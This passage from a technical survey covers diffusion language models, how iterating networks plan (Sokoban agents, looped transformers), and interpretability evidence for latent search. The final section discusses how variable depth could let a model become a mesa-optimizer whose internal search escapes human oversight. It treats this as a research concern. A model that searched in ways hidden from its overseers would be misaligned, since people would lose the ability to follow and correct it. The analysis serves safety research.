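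Restarts add a comparison, but only between finished candidates. Oarga and Du's method is closer to search because it compares candidates throughout the run and uses its remaining steps on the promising ones. In both cases, code outside the network makes the comparison. Neither method keeps a record of failures, so a new candidate can end up in an energy minimum already found to be wrong.

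## Diffusion language models: refining a text in rounds, and whether this amounts to planning

Like an energy-based model, a diffusion language model works on a whole answer at once, but its network predicts tokens directly. In each denoising step, the network takes the unfinished text as input and predicts a token for every open position, and a fixed rule determines which predictions to keep.

### Learning to fill blanks

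The simplest kind is masked diffusion. Training picks a random number $t$ between 0 and 1 and replaces each token of a text with a blank, called a mask, with probability $t$. The network sees what remains on both sides of each blank and has to predict the missing tokens. Makarov, Xu and Kang (2026), in *Fast at the Frontier, Wrong at the Fallback*, give the loss as

$$L=-E\left[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i\ \text{masked}}\log p_\theta(x_i\mid z)\right]$$

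where $z$ is the text with its blanks and $x_i$ is the original token at position $i$. Suppose $t$ is 0.5, three of six tokens are masked, and the network gives the right tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2. The negative logarithms add up to 2.41, and dividing by $t$ gives 4.82. Without the division, lightly masked texts would count for less because they have fewer blanks.

A diffusion model trains on text with randomly chosen tokens masked, so it learns to fill in any set of blanks from the remaining text and can generate tokens in any order.

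### Three rounds on a six-token sentence

Generation starts with every position blank. A common rule fills every position whose most likely token has a probability of at least 0.9. If no position reaches the threshold, a fallback fills the one whose most likely token has the highest probability.

Suppose the prompt asks for a fact about a European capital, and the answer has six tokens:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
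|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | ▢ | ▢ | ▢ | ▢ | ▢ | ▢ |
| After round 1 | ▢ | is | the | capital | of | ▢ |
| After round 2 | ▢ | is | the | capital | of | France |
| After round 3 | Paris | is | the | capital | of | France |

In round 1, the network assigns high probability to the four middle words but not to any city or country. In round 2, "Paris" has a probability of 0.40 and "France" 0.45, so the fallback fills in "France". With "France" in place, the probability of "Paris" rises to 0.99 in round 3.

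Filling both blanks in the same round would be risky because the network predicts each position separately. Suppose the only options were Paris with France and Rome with Italy, each equally likely. If the software drew both words at random in one round, half the sentences would pair a city with the wrong country.

### Remasking and random noise

In plain masked diffusion, the model cannot change a token once it has filled it in. If an early guess clashes with later words, the model can only compensate through the tokens it has yet to fill.

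Remasking turns some filled positions back into blanks so that the network can predict them again. *Binary Discrete Diffusion* (Casado Noguerales, von Rütte and colleagues, 2026) describes a remasking method called ReMDM, in which each position has a small chance of being reconsidered at each step. If that chance is 0.1 and half of the positions should be blank at that stage, a filled position has a 0.05 probability of becoming blank again. A refined version more often reconsiders the positions where the network is least confident.

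Other models add noise by replacing tokens with random ones instead of blanks. The input then doesn't mark which tokens were replaced, so the network learns to treat every token as possibly wrong and can change any of them in any step.

### Blocks and the number of steps

Most large diffusion models write long texts in blocks, finishing and freezing each block before starting the next. Within a block, attention runs in both directions, so a word can depend on words to its right.

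A designer can fix the number of steps in advance. For example, a model that writes 256 tokens in 64 steps fills in four tokens per step. If the model instead fills in every token whose confidence passes a threshold, the number of steps depends on the text, because predictable passages need fewer.

DiffusionGemma, which Google DeepMind made by retraining its Gemma 4 model, uses a more elaborate rule. According to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026), each block starts as 256 random tokens. In every step, the network predicts all 256, and the software ranks the positions from lowest to highest entropy. Going in that order, it accepts each position as long as the entropies of the positions before it add up to at most 0.1. It then replaces the remaining tokens with new random ones.

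If five positions have entropies of 0.01, 0.02, 0.05, 0.30 and 0.90, the software accepts the first four. The first three total 0.08, which is low enough to accept the fourth, but the fourth raises the total to 0.38, which is too high to accept the fifth. Tokens drawn separately conflict only where positions are uncertain, so this rule limits the errors from filling positions in parallel. An accepted token can still change later in the same block. Each step also passes on an average of token vectors, weighted by their predicted probabilities, much as PonderLM does between passes.

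The model finishes the block when the average entropy is at most 0.005 and the most likely tokens are the same as in the previous step. Before the model's second stage of training, this rule sometimes stopped the model too early, because it fell into repeating a few tokens and gave them very high probability.

### Variable steps in use

Google DeepMind reports that DiffusionGemma averages about 12 steps per block and 20 tokens per forward pass. It generates 1,479 tokens per second on one processor, compared with 204 for Gemma 4, or 303 when Gemma 4 drafts several tokens ahead.

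An ordinary model writes 256 tokens in 256 consecutive passes, while DiffusionGemma takes at most 48. Each of its passes processes all 256 positions, so 12 passes use about 12 times as many operations per token as an ordinary model needs. DiffusionGemma is still faster because generating one token at a time leaves most of a processor idle while it loads the weights, and DiffusionGemma uses that idle capacity. With more than about 32 simultaneous users, the idle capacity is gone and Gemma 4 has the higher total throughput.

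The company's test results, in per cent, show what the speed costs. The fourth column comes from running DiffusionGemma's weights as an ordinary left-to-right model:

| Test | Average steps | DiffusionGemma | Same weights, left to right | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 9.1 | 96.3 | 96.6 | 96.7 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 9.4 | 94.5 | 98.2 | 98.8 |
| BigBench EH (mixed reasoning) | 11.9 | 47.6 | 59.1 | 64.8 |
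| AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | 12.6 | 69.1 | 84.2 | 88.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 13.8 | 69.1 | 71.4 | 77.1 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 15.1 | 73.2 | 79.8 | 82.3 |

The number of steps follows difficulty only loosely. Harder programming problems take more steps than easy ones, but BigBench EH, which has the lowest scores, takes fewer steps than GPQA. The same weights also score higher when they generate one token at a time, by 15 points on AIME, although the answers tend to be longer. Google acknowledges the gap in its launch post, *DiffusionGemma*, and recommends Gemma 4 where quality matters most.

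Training for speed also reduced the benefit of extra steps. After the first training stage, the model kept improving with more steps, up to a maximum of 192. The second stage rewarded the model for reaching good answers in few steps. This raised the number of tokens per pass from 5 to nearly 20, but steps beyond 48 then added little.

Mercury 3, a commercial diffusion model from October 2026, is also built for speed. Inception's launch post, *Diffusion at Scale*, reports that it generates 1,068 tokens per second and is more than 40 times as large as the first Mercury. Inception claims that it matches or beats GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 while running four to eight times as fast. Those are fast models, not the strongest ones, so the comparison shows that diffusion competes at the fast end of the market. Both diffusion products use variable depth mainly to reduce computing time.

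### What the rounds can compute

Each denoising step is a full pass through the layers, so more steps mean more serial depth. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* puts the upper bound on DiffusionGemma's serial depth for a very long text at 23,571 elementary steps with one denoising step and 608,016 with 48.

Plain masked diffusion, however, allows at most $n$ useful steps for an answer with $n$ blanks, as many as writing it from left to right. A step that fills no blank leaves the text unchanged, so the next step would only repeat it. If the number of steps stays fixed as the problems grow, total depth is constant and the model is confined to TC⁰, like a single forward pass.

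With about $\log n$ steps, a masked diffusion model can do more, such as determine whether a route connects two points. This follows from theorems about looped transformers, because masked diffusion models are provably equivalent to looped transformers with extra padding. The padding probably matters because a masked model can write to each position only once, whereas a loop overwrites its state.

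Remasking and random noise also allow overwriting, which removes the limit of $n$ steps, but memory is still limited. DiffusionGemma's vocabulary has about 262,000 tokens, or 18 bits per token, so a block of 256 tokens holds at most 4,608 bits, not counting the vectors it passes on. That is enough to keep track of a depth-first search through a Sudoku grid. In principle such a model could search for a long time, but a limit of 48 steps would soon end the search.

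Sudoku also shows that dependence between tokens and lack of depth are separate problems. A proper Sudoku has only one solution, so an ideal network would give the right digit in every cell a probability of 1 and could fill all the cells at once without clashes. A real network needs several rounds because it can't work out all the digits in one pass.

### Countdown and Sudoku

Ye, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Autoregression*, argue that diffusion models plan better than left-to-right ones. Their main test was Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. From 97, 38, 17 and 3, one can reach 14 like this:

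$$97-38=59,\qquad 59-17=42,\qquad 42/3=14$$

A left-to-right model has to write the first equation before it has written anything about how the others will reach the target. Ye and colleagues trained every model in this table on the task, and the scores are in per cent:

| Model | Parameters | 3 numbers | 4 numbers | 5 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left to right, from scratch | 85 million | 95.9 | 45.8 | 5.1 |
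| LLaMA, fine-tuned | 13 billion | 96.5 | 51.1 | 7.4 |
| Left to right, trained on written searches | 250 million | – | 54.2 | – |
| Diffusion | 6 million | 98.1 | 52.0 | 27.0 |
| Diffusion | 85 million | 99.5 | 91.5 | 46.6 |

The left-to-right model's mistakes look like failures of planning. On problems with four numbers, it miscalculated 0.2 per cent of first equations and 48.9 per cent of third ones. Asked to make 87 from 16, 4, 40 and 51, it wrote $51-40=11$, then $16\times4=64$, and then $11+64=87$, which is false. The first equation had already made 87 impossible to reach with correct arithmetic.

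Ye and colleagues' explanation is that a token that is hard to predict from the left alone can be easy when some later tokens are visible, and that random masking trains the network on both cases. During generation, the model fills the easiest positions first, and these then constrain the hard ones. If $42/3=14$ were already in place, for example, the model would only have to make 42 from three numbers, which these models almost always manage. With the best training settings, filling positions in order of the model's confidence gave 91.5 per cent, compared with 85.6 per cent for a random order.

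But much of the advantage remains without repeated rounds. With a single denoising step, the 85-million-parameter diffusion model still solved 75 per cent of the four-number problems, compared with 45.8 per cent for the left-to-right model. Training with the text on both sides of each blank must account for that difference. The rounds mattered more for problems with five numbers, of which the diffusion model solved only 12.7 per cent in one step.

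On Sudoku, a diffusion model with 6 million parameters solved all 1,000 test puzzles, while the fine-tuned LLaMA solved 32.9 per cent. On the third task, 3-SAT with five to nine variables, the diffusion model's lead grew with the number of variables. But even nine variables have only 512 possible assignments, few enough that a model could check them in parallel, without a sequential search.

The left-to-right models also could not write out intermediate steps before answering, except for the one trained on written searches, where a search over five numbers can take 60,000 tokens. The results show that a diffusion model can find solutions that a left-to-right model misses when both must answer directly, but not that diffusion models plan better in general.

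Revising the grid dozens of times did not enable DiffusionGemma to solve Sudoku until it had been trained on the task. Before that training, it used an average of 40.65 of its 48 steps per puzzle and solved none. After fine-tuning, it solved 84.4 per cent of puzzles, using an average of 10.72 steps.

### Keeping several candidates open

Casado Noguerales and colleagues replaced the blank, which doesn't show which tokens the network has considered, with a set of candidates. A Sudoku cell might hold {2, 7, 9}, then {7, 9}, and finally {7}. The basic process in the absorbing version of their method only removes candidates, but in the symmetric version a step can also put one back, so 2 can return if neighbouring cells change.

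They compared both versions with masked diffusion and with uniform diffusion, which uses random tokens as noise, in networks of 43 million parameters. The tasks were Sudoku-Extreme, the box-pushing game Boxoban, and colouring graphs with four colours so that connected nodes differ. The hard subsets contain Sudokus with few given digits, Boxoban levels with long solutions, and graphs ten times as large as in training. Each model had one attempt per problem:

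| Per cent solved | Sudoku | Hard | Boxoban | Hard | Colouring | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate sets, symmetric | 96.3 | 92.7 | 94.3 | 84.7 | 99.4 | 64.1 |
| Uniform | 95.5 | 89.8 | 92.4 | 78.7 | 99.0 | 61.4 |
| Candidate sets, absorbing | 91.2 | 81.1 | 87.3 | 69.1 | 98.8 | 54.8 |
| Masked | 88.0 | 76.1 | 91.3 | 75.5 | 97.4 | 4.9 |

The two methods with revision built into the noise did best on every task, and their lead was largest on hard problems. The other two could also revise their earlier choices, because the researchers tuned a remasking rule, or its equivalent, for each method. Adding revision at generation time thus seems to work less well than training with noise that makes every choice reversible. These experiments compared only kinds of diffusion, so they don't show whether diffusion plans better than left-to-right generation.

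### The easiest-first order on ordinary text

In a Sudoku, every cell has a fixed place and a single right digit, so a confident early answer is usually safe. In a written solution to a word problem, the later text depends on reasoning that doesn't exist yet. Makarov and colleagues tested what this does to the easiest-first order. They gave four open models a block of 128 or 256 positions to fill and compared it with working from the leftmost blank. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, in per cent, for three of them:

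| Model | Any position, several per step | Any position, one per step | Leftmost blank, one per step | From the leftmost blank, several per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion 3B | 54.5 | 55.0 | 88.0 | 88.1 |
| LLaDA 8B | 35.5 | 36.2 | 82.2 | 82.3 |
| Fast-dLLM v2 7B | 79.4 | 82.0 | 86.6 | 85.4 |

Filling several tokens per step did little harm, so clashes between separately drawn tokens cannot explain the low scores. The damage came from filling positions before the text to their left existed, and it was worst for the token that ends the answer. When no token was certain, the fallback often put this one near the end of the block, because training texts often end in padding there. The whole solution then had to fit in front of it. Allowing the end token only at the leftmost blank repaired nearly all of the loss in the Nemotron model, but only about half in LLaDA and almost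 none in Fast-dLLM v2, where other words filled in too early did the harm.

The fallback made 11 to 35 per cent of all choices but started 61 to 72 per cent of the failures that left-to-right filling avoided. To test whether these choices caused the failures, Makarov and colleagues reran failed answers with only that one choice changed. This repaired the answers more often than changing a similar earlier step did.

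The models rarely had much to gain from jumping ahead anyway. When they wrote from left to right, they became confident about 60 to 64 per cent of positions only once those positions were within seven places of the leftmost blank. Working strictly from that blank, they still filled at least 92 per cent as many tokens per pass as when they could jump ahead. *Neither Parallel Nor Sequential* (2026) finds that DiffusionGemma also leans towards a left-to-right order, without following it strictly, and that the order hardly matters for structured data.

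### Plans from another model

If diffusion models planned well, a plan from outside should add little. In March 2026, St Sauver (2026), in *Think First, Diffuse Fast*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write a plan of about 100 tokens for each problem, without seeing the correct answer, and put it in the prompt of LLaDA. He gave the same plans to Llama 3.1 8B, a left-to-right model of equal size. Scores are in per cent:

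| Test | LLaDA | With plan | Llama | With plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 75.6 | 87.2 | 82.0 | 87.7 |
| HumanEval | 37.2 | 50.0 | 45.7 | 47.0 |
| MATH500 | 35.8 | 41.8 | 43.0 | 49.6 |
| Countdown, 3 numbers | 19.1 | 31.2 | 19.1 | 31.2 |

St Sauver attributes LLaDA's larger gains on the first two tests to a coordination problem. In the first steps, the model must settle the beginning and end of a solution while both are still blank, and a plan gives every position something fixed to refer to. LLaDA followed the strategy more than the details, since plans with the wrong strategy cut its accuracy by 16.3 points and plans with altered numbers cut it by 1.1. Doubling the denoising steps added only 3.7 points, and LLaDA's own plans made no difference.

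Some of the benefit surely comes from the planner's ability. Plans from smaller Llama models made LLaDA worse, and on MATH500 the left-to-right model gained slightly more than LLaDA. St Sauver also tested a compressed Llama, which scored 73.2 per cent on GSM8K without a plan, to control for LLaDA's lower starting point. It gained 7.1 points with a plan, less than LLaDA's 11.6, so a difference between the two kinds of model remains.

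Without a plan, LLaDA and Llama do equally badly on three-number Countdown problems, which the models of Ye and colleagues almost always solve. *LaDiR* (2025) points out that Ye and colleagues' models were small and trained only for this task. Filling blanks in any order does not by itself give a general diffusion model the same planning ability.

### Choosing an order and abandoning alternatives

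In Sudoku, filling the easiest positions first amounts to constraint propagation, which is enough until every open cell allows at least two digits. A solver then has to guess, and backtrack if the guess fails. Plain masked diffusion can guess, through the fallback, but it can't backtrack.

Models that revise their text can at least replace a bad guess. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* describes how the model answered a question about how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, when it had to place the answer before the reasoning. At one stage, two versions of the text were about equally likely, one with a two-digit answer, most probably 12, and one with a single-digit answer. The model first chose the single-digit version, with 9 as the answer, then changed the 9 to the correct answer, 8, after filling in the reasoning.

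Here the model revises earlier text in light of later text, which a left-to-right model can't do without writing a correction. This is weaker evidence that the model weighs alternatives. The two versions differed mainly in spacing, because the longer answer pushed every later word one place along. The same study found no case in which the model held two different lines of reasoning. In other runs, the model fixed a wrong answer in place early and could no longer shift the words around it.

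Remasking doesn't keep a record of failures either. Once a position is blank again, the network can choose the same token. Candidate sets come closer to keeping a record, since removing 2 from {2, 7, 9} leaves a smaller set that later steps can read. The solve rates don't show whether the network uses the sets to record dead ends or only to express uncertainty.

Running a model several times is a different way to explore alternatives. In *DiG-Plan*, Li and Zhang (2026) trained two small networks to pick the right tools for a job out of 23. Ten answers from a masked model together contained 94 per cent of the right tools, compared with 32 per cent for a left-to-right model. The gap is weak evidence, however, because the left-to-right model's best answer out of ten was no better than its single answer, which suggests that all ten were the same. On a benchmark of realistic tasks, where they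 also varied the randomness of the left-to-right model, the best of several answers scored 0.787 with diffusion and 0.735 without. On the small task, single answers from the two models were practically equal in quality. The benefit comes from variety between runs, and no run uses the results of another.

Researchers who want a diffusion model to compare alternatives within a run have added the search themselves. Cui, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Planner-Guided Recursive Exploration for Diffusion Language Model Decoding*, published in July, train a small extra network to decide when a half-finished text needs exploring. The software then makes several copies, fills a different uncertain position in each, and runs them all forward for a few steps. It scores copy $j$ after $r$ steps by

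$$s(j)=\alpha\log c_j+\log\sum_{\text{filled}}c_i$$

where $c_j$ is the confidence in the token it tried, the sum adds up the confidences of all the tokens filled since, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two.

Suppose $\alpha$ is 1. In one copy, the software tries a token with a confidence of 0.3, and four more positions then fill up with confidences totalling 3.8. In another, it tries a token with a confidence of 0.5, but only one more position fills up, with a confidence of 0.95. The scores are 0.13 and −0.74, so the software keeps the first copy and drops the second. If the scores are too close, it runs the copies further, and it can branch again from a promising one.

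Cui and colleagues report a better balance of accuracy and speed than earlier decoding methods. Their procedure explores and abandons alternatives, but the copying, scoring and choosing happen outside the diffusion model. The score also favors choices that make the rest of the text easy to fill in, and even a wrong guess can lead to a confident continuation.

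## Looking inside: do iterating networks search?

To search without outside software such as Cui and colleagues', a network would have to generate, score and drop candidates in its latent state. Solve rates cannot show whether it does.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, separate having a plan from searching for one. A plan is a sequence of future actions. Search generates several complete or partial plans, evaluates their predicted outcomes and selects the best. A network could also get a plan by pattern completion, which maps familiar layouts straight to moves, or by constraint propagation, which works out forced moves one after another. Four signs together would point to search:

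1. The latent state holds several competing candidates at once.
2. Some signal in the state rates them.
3. The network abandons a candidate because another rates higher.
4. Changing the candidates or the signal changes the output.

Constraint propagation can produce the first sign, as when a Sudoku cell still allows 2, 7 and 9, but it removes only candidates that break a rule, not those that are merely worse than others. The fourth sign is included because what looks like a plan may be a by-product that the network doesn't use. The list is imperfect because a depth-first search may hold its candidates one after another and so lack the first sign.

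### A recurrent agent that plays Sokoban

The best evidence comes from Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. The player cannot pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained agents on it by model-free reinforcement learning, which rewards good results but gives the agent no simulator of the game and no search procedure. Their network, DRC, has three recurrent layers. Each keeps a vector for every square of the board and updates it from the neighbouring squares. Before every move, the network runs all three layers three times, which makes nine layers of sequential computation. Each run is called a tick. The network's state carries over from one move to the next.

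After a billion training steps, DRC solved 99 per cent of test levels. A large network without recurrence solved 96 per cent, and an agent with a built-in model for simulating moves solved 84 per cent.

To test whether DRC could benefit from more computation, Guez and colleagues replaced up to ten of its first moves with actions that did nothing. The board stayed the same, so the agent gained only extra ticks. Its success rate on medium-difficulty levels rose by about 5 per cent. A simpler recurrent network without the grid of vectors did not improve, so recurrence alone does not explain the improvement. Guez and colleagues defined planning by behaviour, and their results do not show what happens inside the network.

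### Walking in circles to gain time

Taufeeque and colleagues trained their own DRC and found a similar gain of 4.7 per cent from six idle steps, with a slight decline beyond 16. Without the idle steps, the agent put its first box on a target about four moves too early in the levels that those steps helped it solve.

The agent also sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, mostly within the first five moves of a level. Every move costs it 0.1 points of reward, so this looks like a flaw that training failed to remove. Taufeeque and colleagues suspected instead that the agent was gaining time to compute, and tested this in several ways:

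- Six forced idle steps at the start removed about 75 per cent of the early circles.
- When the agent was about to walk in a circle, they made it stand still for the same number of steps. In at least 60 per cent of levels, it then followed its original path for 30 moves or more.
- They retrained agents that could stand still more cheaply than they could move. Idle steps replaced much of the circling, while the total time spent on the two stayed roughly constant.

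The agent's plan, as decoded from its latent state, was also worse than usual when a circle began, and it improved about 60 per cent faster during circles than at comparable moments. Some circles may still be accidents, but most seem to give the agent time to compute. The agent has in effect learned when to delay a decision, with the penalty for each move acting as a ponder cost, although its designers gave it no halting unit.

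### Decoding the plan and editing it

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) uses linear probes to decode the agent's plan. Each probe is a small classifier, trained separately, that reads the vector for one square. One kind predicts the direction in which a box will next leave that square, if at all, and another predicts the direction from which the agent will next enter it.

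A probe might compute the answer itself instead of reading it from the network. These probes had only 160 parameters each, and similar probes that read the raw board did far worse, so the network must have computed most of the information. When the agent had to stand still for five steps, the decoded plan matched its later moves increasingly well over the 15 extra ticks. In individual levels, routes grew forward from boxes and backward from targets, and a longer route sometimes replaced a short one that was blocked.

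To find out whether the agent used these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short and a long route to the same goal. Left alone, the agent took the short one. They then edited its latent state, adding the probe's vector for "never" to squares on the short route and a direction vector at the start of the long one. The table shows how often the agent solved the level by the long route, in per cent, when they edited each layer:

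| Edited layer | Agent's route, probe vectors | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The random vectors were about as large as the probe's, so a general disturbance cannot account for the difference. In the published examples, the decoded plan also changed to follow the new route. This is strong evidence that the plan drives behaviour, but weaker evidence of search, because the edit itself selected the route by closing off the short one.

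Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder test on standard levels. Their probe predicted box moves 50 steps ahead with at least 90 per cent accuracy. Edits made a box move in the chosen direction in 49 per cent of cases, and in at least one of the three alternative directions in 82.5 per cent. Edits that would have left a box stuck tended to fail.

They nevertheless concluded, with low confidence, that DRC does not search. They found no sign that the network held two plans at once, and they could not decode a value for each plan. The benefit of idle steps also did not track the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine.

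### How the network builds a route

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) revised that account in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* after analysing the network's weights. They examined all 96 channels in DRC's three layers and labelled 59 of them path channels. Each channel holds one number for each square, and a high number in a "right" channel means that a box or the agent will move right when it reaches that square. Erasing what the path channels had stored from earlier steps cut the solve rate by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5 per cent, while erasing an equal number of randomly chosen path channels cut it by 41.3 per cent.

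The network builds a route as follows:

1. Some weights detect boxes and targets and start short path segments there.
2. Other weights extend each segment by one square at a time, forward from a box or backward from a target. They favour going straight and turn mainly when the way ahead is blocked.
3. Obstacles put negative values into the path channels. The extension weights carry these values back along the segment, which erases its last steps and lets another route emerge.
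4. If two routes leave a square in different directions, each suppresses the other, and the stronger one wins.

In one level, a box could reach its target by going down and then right, or right and then down. Both routes were active after the first tick, but the down-then-right route was slightly stronger and soon suppressed the other. When the researchers set the weights between the "down" and "right" channels to zero, both routes stayed active, so the suppression caused the choice.

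The strength of a route is a crude evaluation signal because it does not fall as the route gets longer, even though every move reduces the agent's reward. The agent usually takes the shorter route because the ends of that route connect first. If each end grows by one square per update, a gap of six squares closes after three updates and a gap of ten after five, by which time the shorter route may already have suppressed the longer. The researchers used this effect to make the agent take the longer of two routes. When routes are equally good, the agent can end up taking the one whose direction has the larger weights.

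DRC shows all four signs, at least in a limited form. The 2024 study may have missed the competition because its probes assigned each square a single direction and it looked for a value attached to a whole plan. The network grows many partial routes in parallel and settles conflicts square by square, without comparing the outcomes of complete plans. The extension weights and the competition also appeared in four other networks trained from different random starts. The 2025 paper calls DRC a mesa-optimizer based on this evidence.

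The search has a limited range, however. Taufeeque and colleagues' 2024 study gave the network a new output layer that accepts larger boards and tested it on long zigzag corridors. The network solved them on grids of up to 15 × 15 squares but failed on larger ones, no matter how many idle steps it had. The later study got the agent through a 40 × 40 level by multiplying the extension weights by 1.4, which kept long routes stable. The limit was apparently the strength of the signal along a route, which more steps could not make up for.

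### More loops for longer puzzles

DRC always runs three ticks per move. In *Looped Actor*, Rusch, Seyde and colleagues (2026) trained a looped transformer whose number of loops varies from move to move. The model is adapted from the fixed-point network FPRM. It stops looping when its probabilities for the next action barely change between loops, with a maximum of 16 loops in training. It carries nothing over between moves, so it must plan from scratch each time.

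On the Sokoban levels it solved, the agent used about 6 loops when one push remained and more than 10 when 19 remained. On levels it failed, the number of loops was not meaningfully related to the number of pushes. An agent that always ran 16 loops did equally well, while agents fixed at 4 or 8 did worse. More than 95 per cent of the adaptive agent's runs stopped before the sixteenth loop, so halting saved computation without improving the result.

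Rusch and colleagues also trained probes to predict the pushes of an optimal solution, which they computed with a solver:

| Push to predict | No loops (%) | 1 loop (%) | 16 loops (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next | 27 | 50 | 75 |
| Sixteenth from now | 16 | 27 | 30 |

A random choice among pushes that hit no obstacle would be right about the next push 42 per cent of the time. The loops therefore add a lot of information about the next push but little about distant ones.

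This is good evidence that the network uses more loops on harder problems in this task, but it does not show which algorithm the network runs. More loops mean that the choice of action took longer to settle, which could happen in a search or in a long chain of forced deductions. The probes predict one solution and were not designed to detect rejected alternatives. Rusch and colleagues also did not edit the latent state, so the causal role of the decoded pushes is unknown.

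### Decoding Huginn loop by loop

In language models, researchers have mostly looked for hidden reasoning steps, which are easier to define than rival plans. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* used problems like 2 × 3 + 1, where the intermediate result is 6 and the answer is 7, and found no clear sign of such steps in Huginn.

The study decoded the state with the logit lens, which applies the model's output head directly, and the coda lens, which runs the model's closing layers first. On 67 problems that Huginn answered correctly, the intermediate result and the answer both rose quickly in the early loops. Their order tended to reverse around loop 6, which might mean that the model used the intermediate result to revise its answer, but the researchers did not test this.

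The decoded tokens depend heavily on the choice of decoder. After the last layer of a loop, the logit lens gave words such as "friendships" and "impulse", while the coda lens gave digits for the same state.

*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* used a different decoder and did find unspoken intermediate concepts. The Jacobian lens estimates the average effect of a small change in one layer's state on the state at a later layer, and uses this estimate to translate the earlier state into words. When Huginn was given a prompt about the currency of the country with the Eiffel Tower, its state could be decoded as "French" by the third loop. When Ouro was given a prompt about the currency of a country shaped like a boot, its state could be decoded as words like "footwear" in the first loop and "Italy" in the second.

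Such concepts stayed readable in Huginn through all 16 loops, as they would if the state stored earlier results. To test whether it did, the researchers changed the input that Huginn receives again at every loop. When they removed it from loop 8 onwards, the correct answer's rank among all tokens fell from about 11th to 2,749th within one loop, then to chance level. When they replaced it with a prompt that differed in one word, the output switched to the new prompt's answer in all 30 tests, even when only the last few loops received the new prompt.

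Huginn's state therefore seems to hold information for only about two loops unless the input supplies it again. On these short prompts, later loops mostly repeat a brief computation. A long search would need a record of what it had already ruled out, which the prompt cannot provide.

The wider behaviour of looped models also fits refinement better than search. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo et al., 2026) tracked four models on school mathematics problems. In three of them, including Huginn, each layer soon produced nearly the same state in every loop, and its attention pattern settled too. After that, further loops cannot examine anything new. The state of the fourth model, Ouro, kept drifting, though its attention patterns remained similar over the first eight loops. These measurements do not rule out a short search before the state settles.

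### An apparent rejected answer in Ouro

One example from Ouro looks more like a choice between candidates. Asked which currency the boot-shaped country used before 2002, Ouro correctly answered the Italian lira. "Euro" was most prominent in the second loop, and its count in the decoded states then fell from 259 to 188. The count for "Italy" rose from 177 to 390. Huginn wrongly answered "Euro", and "Italy" hardly appeared in its state.

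The fading of "euro" looks like the network dropping a worse candidate, but a first association could also fade because later loops had better information. "Italy" is a step towards the answer, not a rival to "euro", and no one identified a signal that rated the two.

Results from editing Ouro's state are similarly ambiguous. When the researchers replaced one concept with another in loops 2 to 4, the answer changed to match in 38 per cent of trials, compared with 21 per cent when they edited loop 2 alone. In the failed trials, the new answer was prominent after loop 2, but the original ranked first again by loop 4. Ouro might have evaluated the new answer and rejected it. It could equally have repeated its computation on the prompt and overwritten the edit, which is how the researchers interpret the result.

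### Which systems show which signs

By contrast, Casado Noguerales and colleagues built some of these signs into their candidate-set diffusion model. The probability the network assigns to a token controls how readily the process removes that token from a position's set or restores it. However, each position has its own set, so if one cell holds {2, 7} and another {7, 9}, the sets don't record which digits belong together in one solution.

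| System | Several candidates at once | Evaluation signal | Abandons a worse candidate | Causal effect on output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRC | Yes, partial routes | Yes, but crude | Yes | Yes |
| Looped Actor | Not tested | Not identified | Not tested | Not tested |
| Huginn | Not found | Not found | Not found | Yes, for single concepts |
| Ouro | One suggestive example | Not found | One suggestive example | Yes, for single concepts |
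| Candidate-set diffusion | Yes, by design | Yes, token probabilities | Can remove unlikely tokens | Yes, by design |

The gaps for language models partly reflect the available tools. In Sokoban, each square of the board has its own place in the latent state, so researchers know where to look for a route. In language models, the Jacobian lens detects only single-token concepts that currently affect the model's next token, so it would miss an alternative that the model had represented but wasn't yet using.

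## What variable depth implies for mesa-optimizers and for oversight

The Sokoban agent DRC learned a crude search that works on one kind of puzzle. With variable depth, a much more capable model might learn a more general search and run it entirely in its latent state. It could become a mesa-optimizer without anyone intending it, and people might be unable to follow the search.

### From more steps to a learned optimizer

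The argument that variable depth makes mesa-optimizers more likely has four steps:

1. On varied tasks, searching for a good action works better than relying on stored rules, so training favours networks that search.
2. Searching through long plans takes many serial steps.
3. A fixed stack of layers limits the number of serial steps, and so limits how far a network can search.
4. A network that sets its own depth escapes this limit, so training can produce a mesa-optimizer where a fixed stack would have had to rely on stored rules.

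Hubinger and colleagues support the claim about varied tasks with a toy model. They measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining possibilities. Training has $P$ bits to spend. It can use them to tune the network's behaviour separately for each of $N$ situations, or to build a search procedure that contributes $x$ bits in every situation. If building the procedure costs $f(x)$ bits, each situation gets a total of

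$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x$$

and the model assumes that training finds the $x$ with the highest total. Suppose $P$ is 4,000 and $f(x)=10x^2$:

| Number of situations | Best $x$ | Bits per situation from tuning | Bits per situation from search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 199.5 | 1 |
| 200 | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| 400 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

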